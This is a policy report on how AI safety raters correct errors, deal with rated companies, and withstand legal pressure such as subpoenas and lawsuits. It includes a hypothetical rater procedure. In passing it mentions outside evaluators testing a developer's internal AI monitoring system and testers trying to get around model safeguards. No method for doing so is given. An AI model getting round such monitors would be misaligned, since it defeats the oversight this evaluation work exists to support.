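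| First-round agreement between scorers | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |

The average score rose from 37 to 58 between the two editions. New information that companies disclosed during the process, both in their first reports and in reply to their draft scores, accounted for 14.2 points of the 2024 average. Without it, the average would have been about 44.

Some of the remaining seven points may have come from companies pointing to public information that the researchers had missed in 2023. But companies had also published more in the meantime, and the group had changed, with six new companies joining and two from the first edition declining to take part. Bommasani and colleagues don't give a separate figure for corrected mistakes.

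For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) sent draft scores to all 13 companies, including the six that had not submitted a report. On average, companies "clarified, corrected, or otherwise updated" their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.71 points.

These averages probably cover only the seven companies that submitted reports, because a total of 68 points divided by seven gives 9.71, and no whole number of points divided by 13 does. In that case, the seven companies made about 132 updates and gained 68 points, or roughly one point for every two updates. The averages would then not measure how often companies that had not submitted reports, such as Anthropic and xAI, got a score changed.

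The 2023 and 2025 results are not directly comparable, so they don't establish that objections became more than three times as successful or that the draft scores became less accurate. In 2025 a company could read why it had lost a point, disclose what was missing and get the point, whereas in 2023 it could only argue about evidence that already existed. The researchers had also replaced most of the indicators, keeping only nine unchanged and making several others stricter, so companies had more unfamiliar requirements to misread the first time.

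The researchers made a few of the 2025 changes to apply each criterion the same way to every company, rather than because of what a company disclosed. Such a correction can raise the score of a company that never complained, or lower a score that was too generous.

The response stage changed some scores substantially. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, the most of any company, and finished with 66. Without them it would have scored 47, one point above the large middle group, whose scores ranged from 26 to 46. Companies that wrote their own reports and discussed them at length scored considerably higher than the rest. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend a good deal on how much effort a company puts in.

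That is a reasonable result for a transparency index, which is meant to get companies to disclose more, but it would be worse for a safety rating. If a developer responded to a draft grade by sending METR or the Future of Life Institute a newly written policy, the policy might deserve some credit, but the developer wouldn't have been any safer when the rater examined it. A rater can record whether each change to a grade came from evidence it had overlooked or from something the company did after seeing the draft.

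Developers may not repeat new disclosures in the next index. AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions for the 2024 index but not for the 2025 index. Its 2024 score, though accurate when Stanford published it, would have misled anyone who relied on it a year later.

### What agreement between scorers can show

In 2023, Stanford's two scorers disagreed on 148 of the 1,000 scores. Asking the companies about their scores afterwards led to a net gain of ten points. Having a second person score everything therefore turned up more doubtful scores than asking the companies did, although it took much more of the researchers' time. A second scorer can also find scores that are too high, which companies have no reason to report.

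The 85.2% agreement rate overstates how consistent the scorers were, because two people guessing on yes-or-no questions will often give the same answer. Stanford CRFM reports Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for this. Its value was 0.67, which implies that the scorers would have agreed about 55% of the time by chance, and that their actual agreement was about two-thirds of the way from 55% to 100%.

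The agreement rate barely changed in 2024, when the scorers disagreed on 206 of 1,400 scores. In 2025 it rose to 89.4%, with 138 disagreements out of 1,300. The stricter indicators may have left less room for interpretation. Scorers can also agree more easily about a company that discloses almost nothing, and average scores fell from 58 to about 41 that year, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the scorers had become more careful.

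Two scorers can also agree and both be wrong, for example because neither found the right document. In the 2025 edition, the AI agent and the researchers searched the same kinds of sources for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators per company, and missed information that the researchers had found on eight.

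Not every missed document would have changed a score, and the researchers had to check the agent's findings because it sometimes returned material that only looked relevant. Still, 13 indicators per company is a lot compared with the 1.25 points that companies gained by objecting in 2023. The comparison is loose, because the indicators and most of the companies were different, but it suggests that when a company doesn't object to a score, this is weak evidence that the rater found everything relevant.

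Wan and colleagues found that the human researchers' main problem was failing to find information, which tends to make a company look less open than it is. Companies have good reason to report these mistakes. The bias from hearing only from rated companies may therefore do less harm in a transparency index than in a safety rating, where the rater may have overlooked an accident or a broken promise that the company has little reason to report.

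### The AI Safety Index

Grades in the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index are much harder to correct by formula. The index has 37 indicators for its nine companies, but its seven reviewers grade whole domains, such as risk assessment, and choose their own weights. Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise.

In Stanford's index, a mistake on one indicator changes the total by one point. Suppose the Future of Life Institute's evidence sheet wrongly stated that Google DeepMind offered no rewards to outsiders who report safety flaws in its models. The institute could correct the sheet, but it couldn't work out the new grade without asking the reviewers how they would have graded the company with the right information, because some may have ignored the indicator and others may have given it a lot of weight.

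Companies can supply information through a survey before the reviewers start grading. For the July edition, the Future of Life Institute sent the survey on April 20, and the reviewers received the evidence on June 3. Axios reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer. The institute published the other five companies' answers in full.

Companies answer the survey before they know what the institute will say about them, so the survey, though useful, doesn't let them check the institute's facts. For example, none of its four sections is about military work. Anthropic completed the survey, and the reviewers then criticised the company's military engagements using other evidence. A company that had seen the evidence sheet could have disputed or accepted the facts behind that criticism.

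The methods that the Future of Life Institute set out in its July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026 editions don't include showing companies the evidence sheets or grades before release, printing their replies, or hearing appeals. All three editions invite comments and suggestions by e-mail. The institute may still check particular facts with companies informally.

The contents page of the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), lists an appendix of company responses straight after the company survey. The responses are probably answers to the survey, as in later editions, but they could include replies to the grades.

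The schedule had room for a short check by the companies. In 2025 the reviewers finished grading the summer edition on July 9, and the institute published it on July 17, leaving five full working days in between. The European rule for ESG ratings requires only two. The institute would have had to prepare its report during the same days, but it could also have sent companies the evidence sheets before the reviewers began.

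The July 2026 edition's summary of the method gives the number of companies as eight but lists nine, another small mistake that such a check might have caught. OpenAI's misprinted C+ also hides a drop in its grade, from a C+ in December 2025 to the C shown on the Future of Life Institute's web page. Someone who read only the results text would think the grade hadn't changed.

That fall also shows that a small change in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI's score went from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ requires 2.3. If four reviewers had graded each of the six domains, there would have been 24 grades. Raising two of them by one step each would have added 0.025 to OpenAI's average, enough to keep its C+.

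OpenAI can't find out how close it came, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. It also can't tell whether its own conduct contributed to the drop. Since December, two reviewers had left the panel, one had joined, and the institute had added two indicators. Any of these changes could move an average by 0.03.

The institute has good reason to keep each reviewer's grades confidential, because several reviewers are academics who work on AI and might grade less candidly if a large developer could see who had failed it. The institute could still explain more without identifying them, for example by publishing the range of grades in each domain. Its two 2025 editions gave numerical scores for domains alongside the letters, but the domain tables in the July 2026 edition give only letters, which makes the final averages harder to check.

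The institute is more open about evidence. Outsiders never saw the letters that companies sent to Stanford in 2023, whereas the institute publishes the sheets the reviewers used, with links to the sources, so anyone can look for mistakes. A rival company or a campaign group, for example, can point out that a sheet leaves out a safety incident. This can help the institute find and correct grades that are too high, provided someone reads the sheets and the institute acts on what they find.

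It also warned readers of the 2025 editions about events that happened too late to be considered. The July edition listed the release of xAI's Grok 4, and the December edition listed four new models. Readers can use such notices to see which parts of the evidence to distrust, although the notices don't correct the grades.

Answering the survey can improve a company's grade, because doing so is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Meta didn't answer in December 2025 but did in 2026, and its grade for that domain rose from D- to D+. xAI stopped answering and fell from C to D. But Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered both times and still fell from C- to D, so answering the survey can't account for all of these changes. As with Stanford's index, a company that refuses to deal with the rater may lose marks for reasons that have little to do with its models' safety.

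### SaferAI and borrowed evidence

Errors are easier to locate in SaferAI's ratings than in those of the other two public raters, because SaferAI publishes the passage and the reasoning behind every score. A company can therefore name the criterion and quote the sentence that the scorers missed.

It is unclear whether SaferAI shows companies their scores before publication, or how it handles a formal objection afterwards. It does appear to keep its public ranking current, and last updated it in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Updating the ranking fixes outdated scores, but readers who relied on an old score can't tell from the update whether it was wrong from the start or became outdated.

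Errors in SaferAI's work can also spread to the Future of Life Institute's ratings. In July 2025 the institute imported SaferAI's assessment into its section on safety frameworks. From December 2025 the institute's own reviewers did the scoring, but it continued to use SaferAI's indicators, and its July 2026 edition also drew on evidence SaferAI supplied.

Sharing evidence saves a small nonprofit a lot of work and means a second group looks at the same documents. But suppose SaferAI had overlooked Meta's procedure for stopping a dangerous training run. The omission could lower Meta's standing in both ratings, and a reader might take the agreement between them as confirmation. If SaferAI later corrected its score, the mistake would remain in the other index until somebody told the institute. AI raters have no duty to pass corrections on to each other, whereas a debt collector in the United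 States must send a correction to every nationwide credit bureau it misinformed.

Evidence taken from another organisation can also be out of date. The July 2026 index used a list of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch, which had last updated its site in September 2025. The institute added research published after that date and covered companies missing from the list. It disclosed both steps, so a company whose research was missing would know whom to tell.

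### METR and the companies that grant it access

METR's reviews need a different correction procedure from SaferAI's scores, which anyone can check against the published frameworks. Much of METR's evidence belongs to the company under review, so only METR and Anthropic can check some of METR's statements about Anthropic against the internal documents behind them.

When a company revises a report that METR has reviewed, METR publishes both its original review and an updated one, as it did over Anthropic's miscounted staff survey. If METR had replaced the original review, readers would have seen only the higher rating for clarity and might have assumed it had always been that high.

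Keeping the first version online is less comfortable for the company, because a mistake it has fixed stays visible. That seems fair as long as the old version points clearly to the new one, so that an investor who read the original in February can see exactly what changed.

In this case, though, the original mistake was Anthropic's. The two versions show how METR responds when a company improves its report, which is easier for a rater than admitting that it misread the evidence. They show little about what METR would do if Anthropic proved that METR had miscounted.

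METR's access agreements have given companies different amounts of control. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, the companies had to approve the release of any non-public evidence but had no editorial control. For example, if METR had concluded from an internal log that one company's monitoring often failed, the company could have kept the log out of the report, but it couldn't have made METR change "often" to "sometimes".

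This division of power is sensible in principle, but withholding evidence can weaken a conclusion almost as much as rewriting it. Without the log, readers can't judge for themselves whether "often" is fair and have to trust METR, which a sceptical customer may decide not to do.

Anthropic's redactions in November 2026 show how much evidence a company can remove from a review under an agreement of this kind. Anthropic said it made them because publishing the evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is plausible, and companies would be less willing to allow another review if one spread dangerous or commercially valuable knowledge. But other experts had no chance to examine the evidence, and they might have drawn a different conclusion from it.

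The redactions also make correction more one-sided. Anthropic could have objected and quoted the document if METR had interpreted a redacted passage too harshly, but Anthropic's own staff would have been best able to notice an interpretation that was too generous. They may be reluctant to speak up, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, which one of them linked to communications with METR.

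METR warned readers about the redactions. The warning would have been more useful if METR had also said which conclusions depended most on the redacted material, although a company might think even that reveals too much.

Anthropic had even more power in METR's spring 2026 pilot, when it could have vetoed publication altogether. An unused veto can still influence a review if the authors soften a criticism to avoid a confrontation, and outsiders cannot detect this.

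Even without a veto, a company can refuse METR access for its next review. METR has still published conclusions that Anthropic probably didn't want to see, including that Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. This is some evidence that the need for access hasn't silenced METR. The evidence would be stronger if METR had published a harsh verdict, lost its access and then kept reviewing the company from public sources.

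### The raters compared

In the table, "none described" means the rater's published method doesn't mention the step, and "unclear" means the evidence doesn't settle whether the rater takes it.

| | Stanford's transparency index | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Yes, all draft scores with reasons | None described in the 2025 and 2026 editions | Unclear | Yes, at least where the company must clear non-public evidence |
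| Reply | Private before release; in 2023 companies were also invited to publish a response | Survey answers published, but companies write them before grading | Unclear | Unclear |
| Correction log | None described, but each paper reports average changes before release | None described | Unclear, though it updates its ranking | Original and updated reviews both available |
| Appeal | Objections go back to the research team | None described | Unclear | Unclear |
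| Company veto | None over scores; in 2024 companies approved the release of their own reports | None described | None needed, because the evidence is public | Depends on the agreement: a full veto in one pilot, control over non-public evidence in later work |

Stanford's procedure is the most complete of the four, but it lacks an independent appeal because members of the team that scored a company also hear its objections. They may be reluctant to admit a mistake, or may give way to a company because they need its cooperation next year. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that future editions might use scorers from outside the research team, mainly to test whether other people would reach the same scores. Those outside scorers could also hear objections.

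Even a university team can have conflicts of interest. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the 2025 index, took a job at Google in October 2025, two months before the index came out with Google's score. Wan and colleagues disclosed this, said the team had finalised the scores before then, and had another researcher review Klyman's contributions. An outside reviewer would have been more convincing than a colleague, but the disclosure at least lets readers take the conflict into account.

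The lack of a public correction log matters most after a rating is published, when mistakes can mislead people. Stanford's figures cover only changes made before release. They don't show how many mistakes remained after release, how long each took to fix, or whether the researchers told people who had used the old score. Stanford keeps its scores and reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, which stores a history of changes to each file, but such a history doesn't usually explain why a score was wrong.

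Stanford's experience answers the common worry that companies will negotiate much higher scores if they see them before publication. In 2023 the companies saw every score and the reason for it, and eight of them objected, yet their scores rose by little more than a point each. They could not stop publication, and the rule about which evidence counted left them little to bargain with. Scores rose much more in later editions, after the researchers decided to credit new disclosures.

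## Legal pressure on AI critics and other raters

A developer can burden a safety rater without suing it or disputing anything it published. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed internal records from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including two that rate AI companies, The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence for a lawsuit, and people outside the lawsuit can receive one. These subpoenas were part of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, was trying to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company.

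The subpoenas contained no defamation claim against the nonprofits. No defamation suit by an AI developer against a safety rater appears in news coverage of the subpoenas or of OpenAI's later dismissal of three safety researchers. One may still have been filed, and a threatening letter that persuaded a small nonprofit to drop a finding would probably stay private.

### What OpenAI asked for

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that a man brought the subpoenas to the door of Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder and only employee, on August 19, 2025. The Midas Project had raised less than $75,000 the year before. It had published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history, and had organised an open letter about the company's restructuring that more than 10,000 people signed.

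Johnston received two 15-page subpoenas by e-mail, one for the organisation and one for himself. They required disclosure of all the organisation's funding sources, with dates and amounts, and all its documents and communications about OpenAI's governance and structure. The group had just written a report on OpenAI's governance, so this covered a large part of its files, including confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a question about whether Musk funded him.

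Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, received a subpoena in August, and the institute received one on October 2. Encode, a three-person group that worked on California's SB 53, had to search for everything it had written about that law or its potential effect on OpenAI. Another group reportedly had to do the same for two other California bills.

In The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says the company wanted to preserve evidence and find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Encode had filed a brief in Musk's case opposing the restructuring. Kwon said the other groups also seemed to oppose it, and Musk could in theory have been backing them. Serving a subpoena through a sheriff's deputy, as happened to Encode's lawyer, is standard procedure.

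Kwon also found it suspicious that The Midas Project appeared around the time Musk sued. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*, Johnston replied that the group was 19 months old and had never taken Musk's money. If Johnston wrote that in October 2025, the group began around March 2024, shortly after Musk first sued at the end of February. Kwon was therefore roughly right about the timing, but that is very weak evidence that Musk funded the group.

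OpenAI had a legitimate question about funding. A rater's users would also want to know if a rival developer paid for its grades, and an OpenAI lawyer later argued that some critics' backers might hold shares in competitors worth billions. But OpenAI didn't need every document about its structure to find out about Musk's money, and it is hard to see why it needed Encode's correspondence about SB 53. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the relevance was doubtful even for the funding question. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great".

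In August 2025, a judge who had let OpenAI look into Musk's plans for the company said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much evidence OpenAI sought. By October, Johnston had avoided handing over everything the subpoenas requested. A jury found for OpenAI in Musk's case on May 18, 2026, as Associated Press' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The jury rejected the claim because Musk had sued too late, according to The Next Web's *Musk's trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), so the verdict did not settle who funded OpenAI's critics or whether the subpoenas were fair.

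### Losing without being sued

The recipient of a subpoena this broad must either search years of e-mail and pay a lawyer to read the results, or pay the lawyer to fight it in court. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which its general counsel said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A legal bill of $30,000 would have used up at least 40% of what The Midas Project raised in a year.

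The larger danger for a rater may be losing its sources. A former employee who wants to describe a skipped safety test has to trust the rater to keep the conversation private. If a court can make the rater hand over its notes, the rater can't honestly promise that, and the employee may decide to say nothing. Even if the rater never hands over any notes, a subpoena can deter other potential sources who read about it.

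Johnston then tried to buy insurance against legal costs, and every insurer turned him down. At least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He told Field that the episode "kind of made us uninsurable". The insurers haven't given their side publicly, and some might have refused a one-person group that criticises large companies anyway. But a subpoena from one of the world's most valuable companies is a good reason to expect more legal bills, so an insurer could see a rater as a bad risk even if it thought the rater had done nothing wrong.

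So a nonprofit can end a dispute without paying damages or correcting its reports and still be less able to publish the next one. In the earlier model of a rater's incentives, the threat was a lawsuit over a false accusation. Here a rater is harmed for criticising a company at all, so checking its facts more carefully gives it little protection.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

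The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies a week later. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

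OpenAI denied this. It said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It hasn't said publicly what information was involved. A company may have good reasons not to, since describing a leak can disclose the information again, and employers often avoid discussing former staff in detail.

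More details came out on October 22. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

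This makes the company's account easier to understand. An employer can't check what its staff disclosed in messages that delete themselves, so a developer with valuable secrets could reasonably forbid such messages on any subject. But people also use them for ordinary privacy, and using them doesn't show that anyone passed on a secret. Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about how to share information while doing work OpenAI had asked for.

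OpenAI had also let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spend three weeks that summer testing its internal monitoring system, and METR published the weaknesses it found. In October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. This suggests OpenAI probably wasn't trying to shut out evaluators altogether, though it may have wanted to control which employees talked to them and how.

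The effect on other staff matters to a rater as much as the company's motive. An OpenAI employee whom METR asks for clarification now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after contact with outside researchers, but not exactly which rule they broke. The employee's safest response is to say less or to send every answer through the legal department. OpenAI could reduce this problem without revealing secrets by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an approved evaluator and through which channels.

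### What employees may tell a rater

Most staff at AI developers sign agreements to keep company information confidential. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter saying that such agreements stopped them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the letter gave few details. One would expect this if the agreements did restrict what the signatories could say.

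Legal protection for whistleblowers mostly covers reports to governments. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can't punish staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't list private raters among those recipients. Federal trade secrets law similarly protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not someone who discloses it to a rater such as SaferAI.

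These limits matter less to the Future of Life Institute, which can grade companies from public documents, than to METR, whose access agreements determine what employees may tell it. Either kind of rater may have trouble if an employee offers information the company hasn't approved.

The Supreme Court has protected publishers who print true information of public concern that someone else obtained illegally, as long as the publishers took no part in obtaining it. That helps a rater who receives an internal safety report anonymously. It helps much less if the rater asked an employee to break a confidentiality agreement, because the company could sue the rater for interfering with a contract without having to prove that anything in the rating was false.

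### X Corp. against two of its critics

In July 2023 Musk's X Corp. (formerly Twitter) brought a contract claim against the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in federal court in California. CCDH had published reports saying that X failed to remove most of the hateful posts that CCDH had flagged. X accused CCDH of collecting posts with automated software, which X's terms of service forbid, and of using someone else's login to get into a commercial database of posts. X sought tens of millions of dollars for the advertisers it had lost.

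Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024 and concluded that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. X had not sued for defamation, which would have required it to prove falsehood and actual malice. The judge held that X couldn't avoid those requirements by treating advertisers' reaction to the reports as damage from a breach of contract. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

X's complaint about data collection had some basis, since its terms did ban the practice. AI raters are similarly vulnerable, because safety testers need to try to get around a model's safeguards, and the terms they accept when using a normal account often forbid this. Under Breyer's reasoning, the developer couldn't claim damages for customers it lost because of an unfavourable report, but it could still close the tester's account.

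The case against Media Matters, a liberal nonprofit that monitors the media, went very differently. In November 2023 Media Matters published screenshots of advertisements for Apple, IBM and other large companies beside pro-Nazi posts on X, and several advertisers left. X sued within days in a federal court in Texas. It accepted that the advertisements had appeared beside the posts, but alleged that Media Matters had set up an account to follow only extremists and big brands, refreshed the page until the pairings appeared, and presented them as something ordinary users would see.

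This resembles Suzuki's complaint about the altered rollover course, and reporting the number of attempts is again the best protection.

Media Matters laid off more than a dozen employees in May 2024, and that August Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss X's case against it. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Media Matters' legal fees had reached about $15 million, which is 200 times the annual income Johnston described for The Midas Project. No trial had yet decided whether Media Matters' report was misleading. X's case against Media Matters may have had more merit than its case against CCDH, but the choice of court also contributed to the difference in cost, because Texas's law against suits meant to silence critics doesn't apply in federal court there.

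### When the government joins in

In May 2025 the FTC also sent Media Matters and NewsGuard civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas but need no lawsuit. It was investigating whether groups that rate or criticise media had helped advertisers organise illegal boycotts. The FTC enforces competition law as well as consumer law, so this was within its remit. Competing companies can break competition law by agreeing to boycott someone. A rater that only publishes its opinion and leaves each advertiser to decide is in a much stronger position.

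The FTC asked Media Matters for, among other things, the documents it had given or received in its litigation with X. Media Matters sued, and in August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand because she found it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. In October the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend her order while the FTC appealed. In May 2025 the same appeals court had upheld an order against the Texas attorney general, who had opened his own investigation of Media Matters on the day X sued the group.

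When the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic sought to merge in 2025, the FTC set conditions that restricted the merged company from using lists that steer advertising away from publishers based on their politics or their adherence to journalistic standards. NewsGuard scores publishers on those standards. In February 2026 it sued the FTC, arguing that the agency had violated the First Amendment by demanding NewsGuard's records and cutting it off from a major customer.

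A regulator could do the same to an AI rater without naming it, for example by forbidding government contractors to consider outside safety grades when they choose a model. The rater could keep publishing, but fewer people would have a reason to pay for its work.

Staff can be vulnerable too. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They included CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, who lives in the United States, and a leader of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites. A federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining Ahmed. A rater that employs foreign researchers in the United States has to consider this kind of pressure, and winning a defamation case would not protect them from it.

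### How an anti-SLAPP motion works

SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", a suit meant to silence someone through the cost of defending against it. Anti-SLAPP laws, of which California's is among the strongest, are designed to end such suits before most of that cost arises.

If a rater writes that a developer "did not run the promised test" and the developer sues in a California state court, the rater has 60 days after receiving the complaint to file a motion to strike it. Filing normally stops the developer from demanding the rater's e-mails or questioning its staff, though the judge can allow a limited request for good reason. This pause matters because collecting evidence is often the most expensive part of a case before trial.

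The rater must first show that the claim concerns speech on a public issue, which should be easy for a published safety rating. The developer then has to produce enough evidence to win if a jury believed it. The developer would need evidence that it ran the test and, if it is a public figure, evidence of actual malice. If it can't do so, the judge strikes the claim and orders the developer to pay the rater's legal costs. A rater that loses the motion can appeal immediately, before any trial.

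The motion fails if the developer has good enough evidence, as CalPERS did against the credit rating agencies. If the rater files a frivolous motion, it may have to pay the developer's costs.

More than 35 states have anti-SLAPP laws, but several protect little more than petitions to the government. There is no federal anti-SLAPP law. A company can often sue in federal court if it and the rater are from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether state anti-SLAPP laws apply there. The Second, Fifth, Eleventh and D.C. Circuits have refused to apply several of these laws because they conflict with federal procedure. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allows anti-SLAPP motions but often lets the plaintiff gather evidence first, and in 2025 it ended the right to appeal immediately when a motion fails.

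X's two cases illustrate the difference. In California, CCDH could use the state's anti-SLAPP law to strike X's contract claims, and it used an ordinary motion to dismiss against the federal claim. In Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, Media Matters could not file an anti-SLAPP motion. A developer with good lawyers will make the same comparison between courts before it sues.

### The European directive

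The European Union adopted its own anti-SLAPP rules in *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* and gave member states until May 7, 2026 to put them into national law. A person or organisation sued for speaking on a public matter can ask the court to dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early. The claimant must then show that the claim has enough substance to continue. Courts can also make a claimant provide money in advance to cover the defendant's costs, and can penalise abusive suits.

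The directive also covers suits brought outside the EU. If an American developer won an abusive case in the United States against a rater based in Berlin, German courts would have to refuse to enforce the judgment. The rater could also claim compensation in German courts for what the case had cost it.

The directive covers only disputes with a cross-border element. If Mistral sued a French rater in France over a report that concerned only France, the directive might not apply, though France could extend its own law to such cases. It is also hard to show that a claim is "manifestly unfounded", so a weak claim with some evidence behind it could still go to trial. England is no longer in the EU, and its own early-dismissal law covers only speech about economic crime, so it would rarely help an AI safety rater.

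### Objecting to a subpoena

An anti-SLAPP motion challenges a legal claim, so it usually can't help a rater that has received only a subpoena. Under federal procedure, someone outside the lawsuit can resist a subpoena more cheaply than many recipients realise, by sending written objections, normally within 14 days. The recipient then doesn't have to produce the disputed documents unless a judge orders it, and the company that wants them has to ask for that order. Any such order must protect the recipient from significant expense.

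A rater could object that the request is too broad for the case, or that it would reveal confidential sources. Since 1958, when the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the names of NAACP members, courts have protected the membership and donor lists of groups whose supporters might face retaliation. The Ninth Circuit also gives some protection to a political group's internal strategy discussions, and it gives people who gather information for publication a limited right to keep sources secret, even if they don't work for a newspaper. A judge can override these protections when the evidence is important enough and the company can't get it elsewhere.

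Johnston had to find a lawyer before he could rely on any of this, and a founder who panicked and sent the whole archive could not have got it back. Keeping fewer identifying notes about sources would also limit what a subpoena can reach. A rater has to do this routinely, before any dispute, because destroying documents after a subpoena arrives can be a crime.

### Media liability insurance

Insurance is the usual way to cover the cost of being sued. A media liability policy pays for lawyers and damages if someone sues the publisher for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The publisher pays the first part of each claim, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit.

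Suppose a rater has a $1 million policy and must pay the first $25,000 itself. A developer sues, and the defence costs $700,000 before trial. Under many policies, legal fees count towards the limit, so only about $300,000 would remain for a settlement or damages. The rater would still be far better off than without insurance. But $25,000 would be a third of a year's income for a group as small as The Midas Project, and Media Matters' legal fees were about 15 times the policy's limit.

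Insurers also influence how a dispute ends, because some policies let them limit what they pay if the publisher refuses a settlement they recommend. A rater that believes its finding is true might then have to withdraw it or pay for the rest of the case itself. If it withdraws a correct finding to settle, the insurer saves money but readers lose the warning.

Policies commonly exclude disputes the publisher knew about when it bought the cover, as well as statements it knew were false. Many don't pay for responding to a subpoena unless the buyer has added that cover. So even if an insurer had accepted The Midas Project after August 2025, the policy might not have paid for the dispute that led Johnston to look for insurance. A rater should buy insurance before it publishes anything a large developer will dislike, and should ask whether the policy covers subpoenas and government demands for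 documents.

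## Proposed procedures and legal protections for AI safety raters

A rater can adopt most fair procedures without waiting for courts or legislators, but they are hard to carry out with a small staff. A hypothetical case makes it easier to compare the choices and their drawbacks, including who should pay if the rater still gets something wrong.

### A missing test, from notice to appeal

Suppose a nonprofit with four employees checks whether AI developers keep their safety promises. One developer, Northgate, has promised that before releasing each new model, it will test whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. On March 2, Northgate releases a model with a safety report that gives no result for this test. Two people who recently left the company each tell the nonprofit that the safety team never ran the test. An outside laboratory had finished it on February 24, but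 neither of them knew.

On March 15 the rater sends Northgate the sentence it plans to publish, "Northgate released the model before running the promised test", and the passage containing the promise. The rater leaves out the grade, which Northgate might leak or lobby over, and anything that would identify the rater's sources. Writing the notice takes half a day. If the rater made three such allegations against each of 12 companies, the notices would take one employee 18 working days. The rater could save time by sending routine facts as a single list and writing separate notices only for alleged misconduct.

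Northgate has two weeks to answer, as companies did for Stanford's 2023 index, instead of the one or two days that European rules require. If the accusation is true, waiting means the public goes two more weeks without knowing that the model is untested. If the rater had evidence that people were already using the model to build weapons, it should alert the authorities at once, without waiting for Northgate's answer.

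The notice also states what evidence would change the rater's mind. Northgate would have to produce a record, made before March 2, that identifies the test and the model version and shows that the test was complete. A letter that an executive wrote after the notice arrived wouldn't be enough. The rater doesn't ask for the results, because its accusation is about timing and the results might contain dangerous details. Asking only for a one-page log also saves work, since a full report might need a biologist to interpret it.

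On March 29 Northgate replies that it completed the test and doesn't publish such results for security reasons. Someone other than the employee who drafted the finding should decide whether that reply is enough. A colleague can do this in two hours, but people who share an office and a funder aren't very independent of each other. An outsider would be more credible but might charge $1,000 a day, so the rater uses outsiders only for confidential evidence and appeals.

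The colleague asks again for a record, gets no reply, and leaves the finding unchanged. The rater publishes it on April 5 alongside Northgate's denial. The accusation is false, although two separate sources made it reasonable. A more cautious rater would have made only the weaker, true claim that the safety report contained no result.

### When the proof is confidential

A large customer cancels its contract on April 9. Three days later, Northgate offers to show the rater the laboratory's log if the rater keeps it secret.

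The rater could refuse to consider confidential evidence and count only public evidence. That would be fair for a transparency score, but not for a claim that a test never happened, and a court might see the refusal as deliberately avoiding the truth. The rater could instead sign a confidentiality agreement and read the log. But a badly worded agreement might stop it from publishing things it had learned elsewhere, and a lawyer might charge $2,500 to check the wording.

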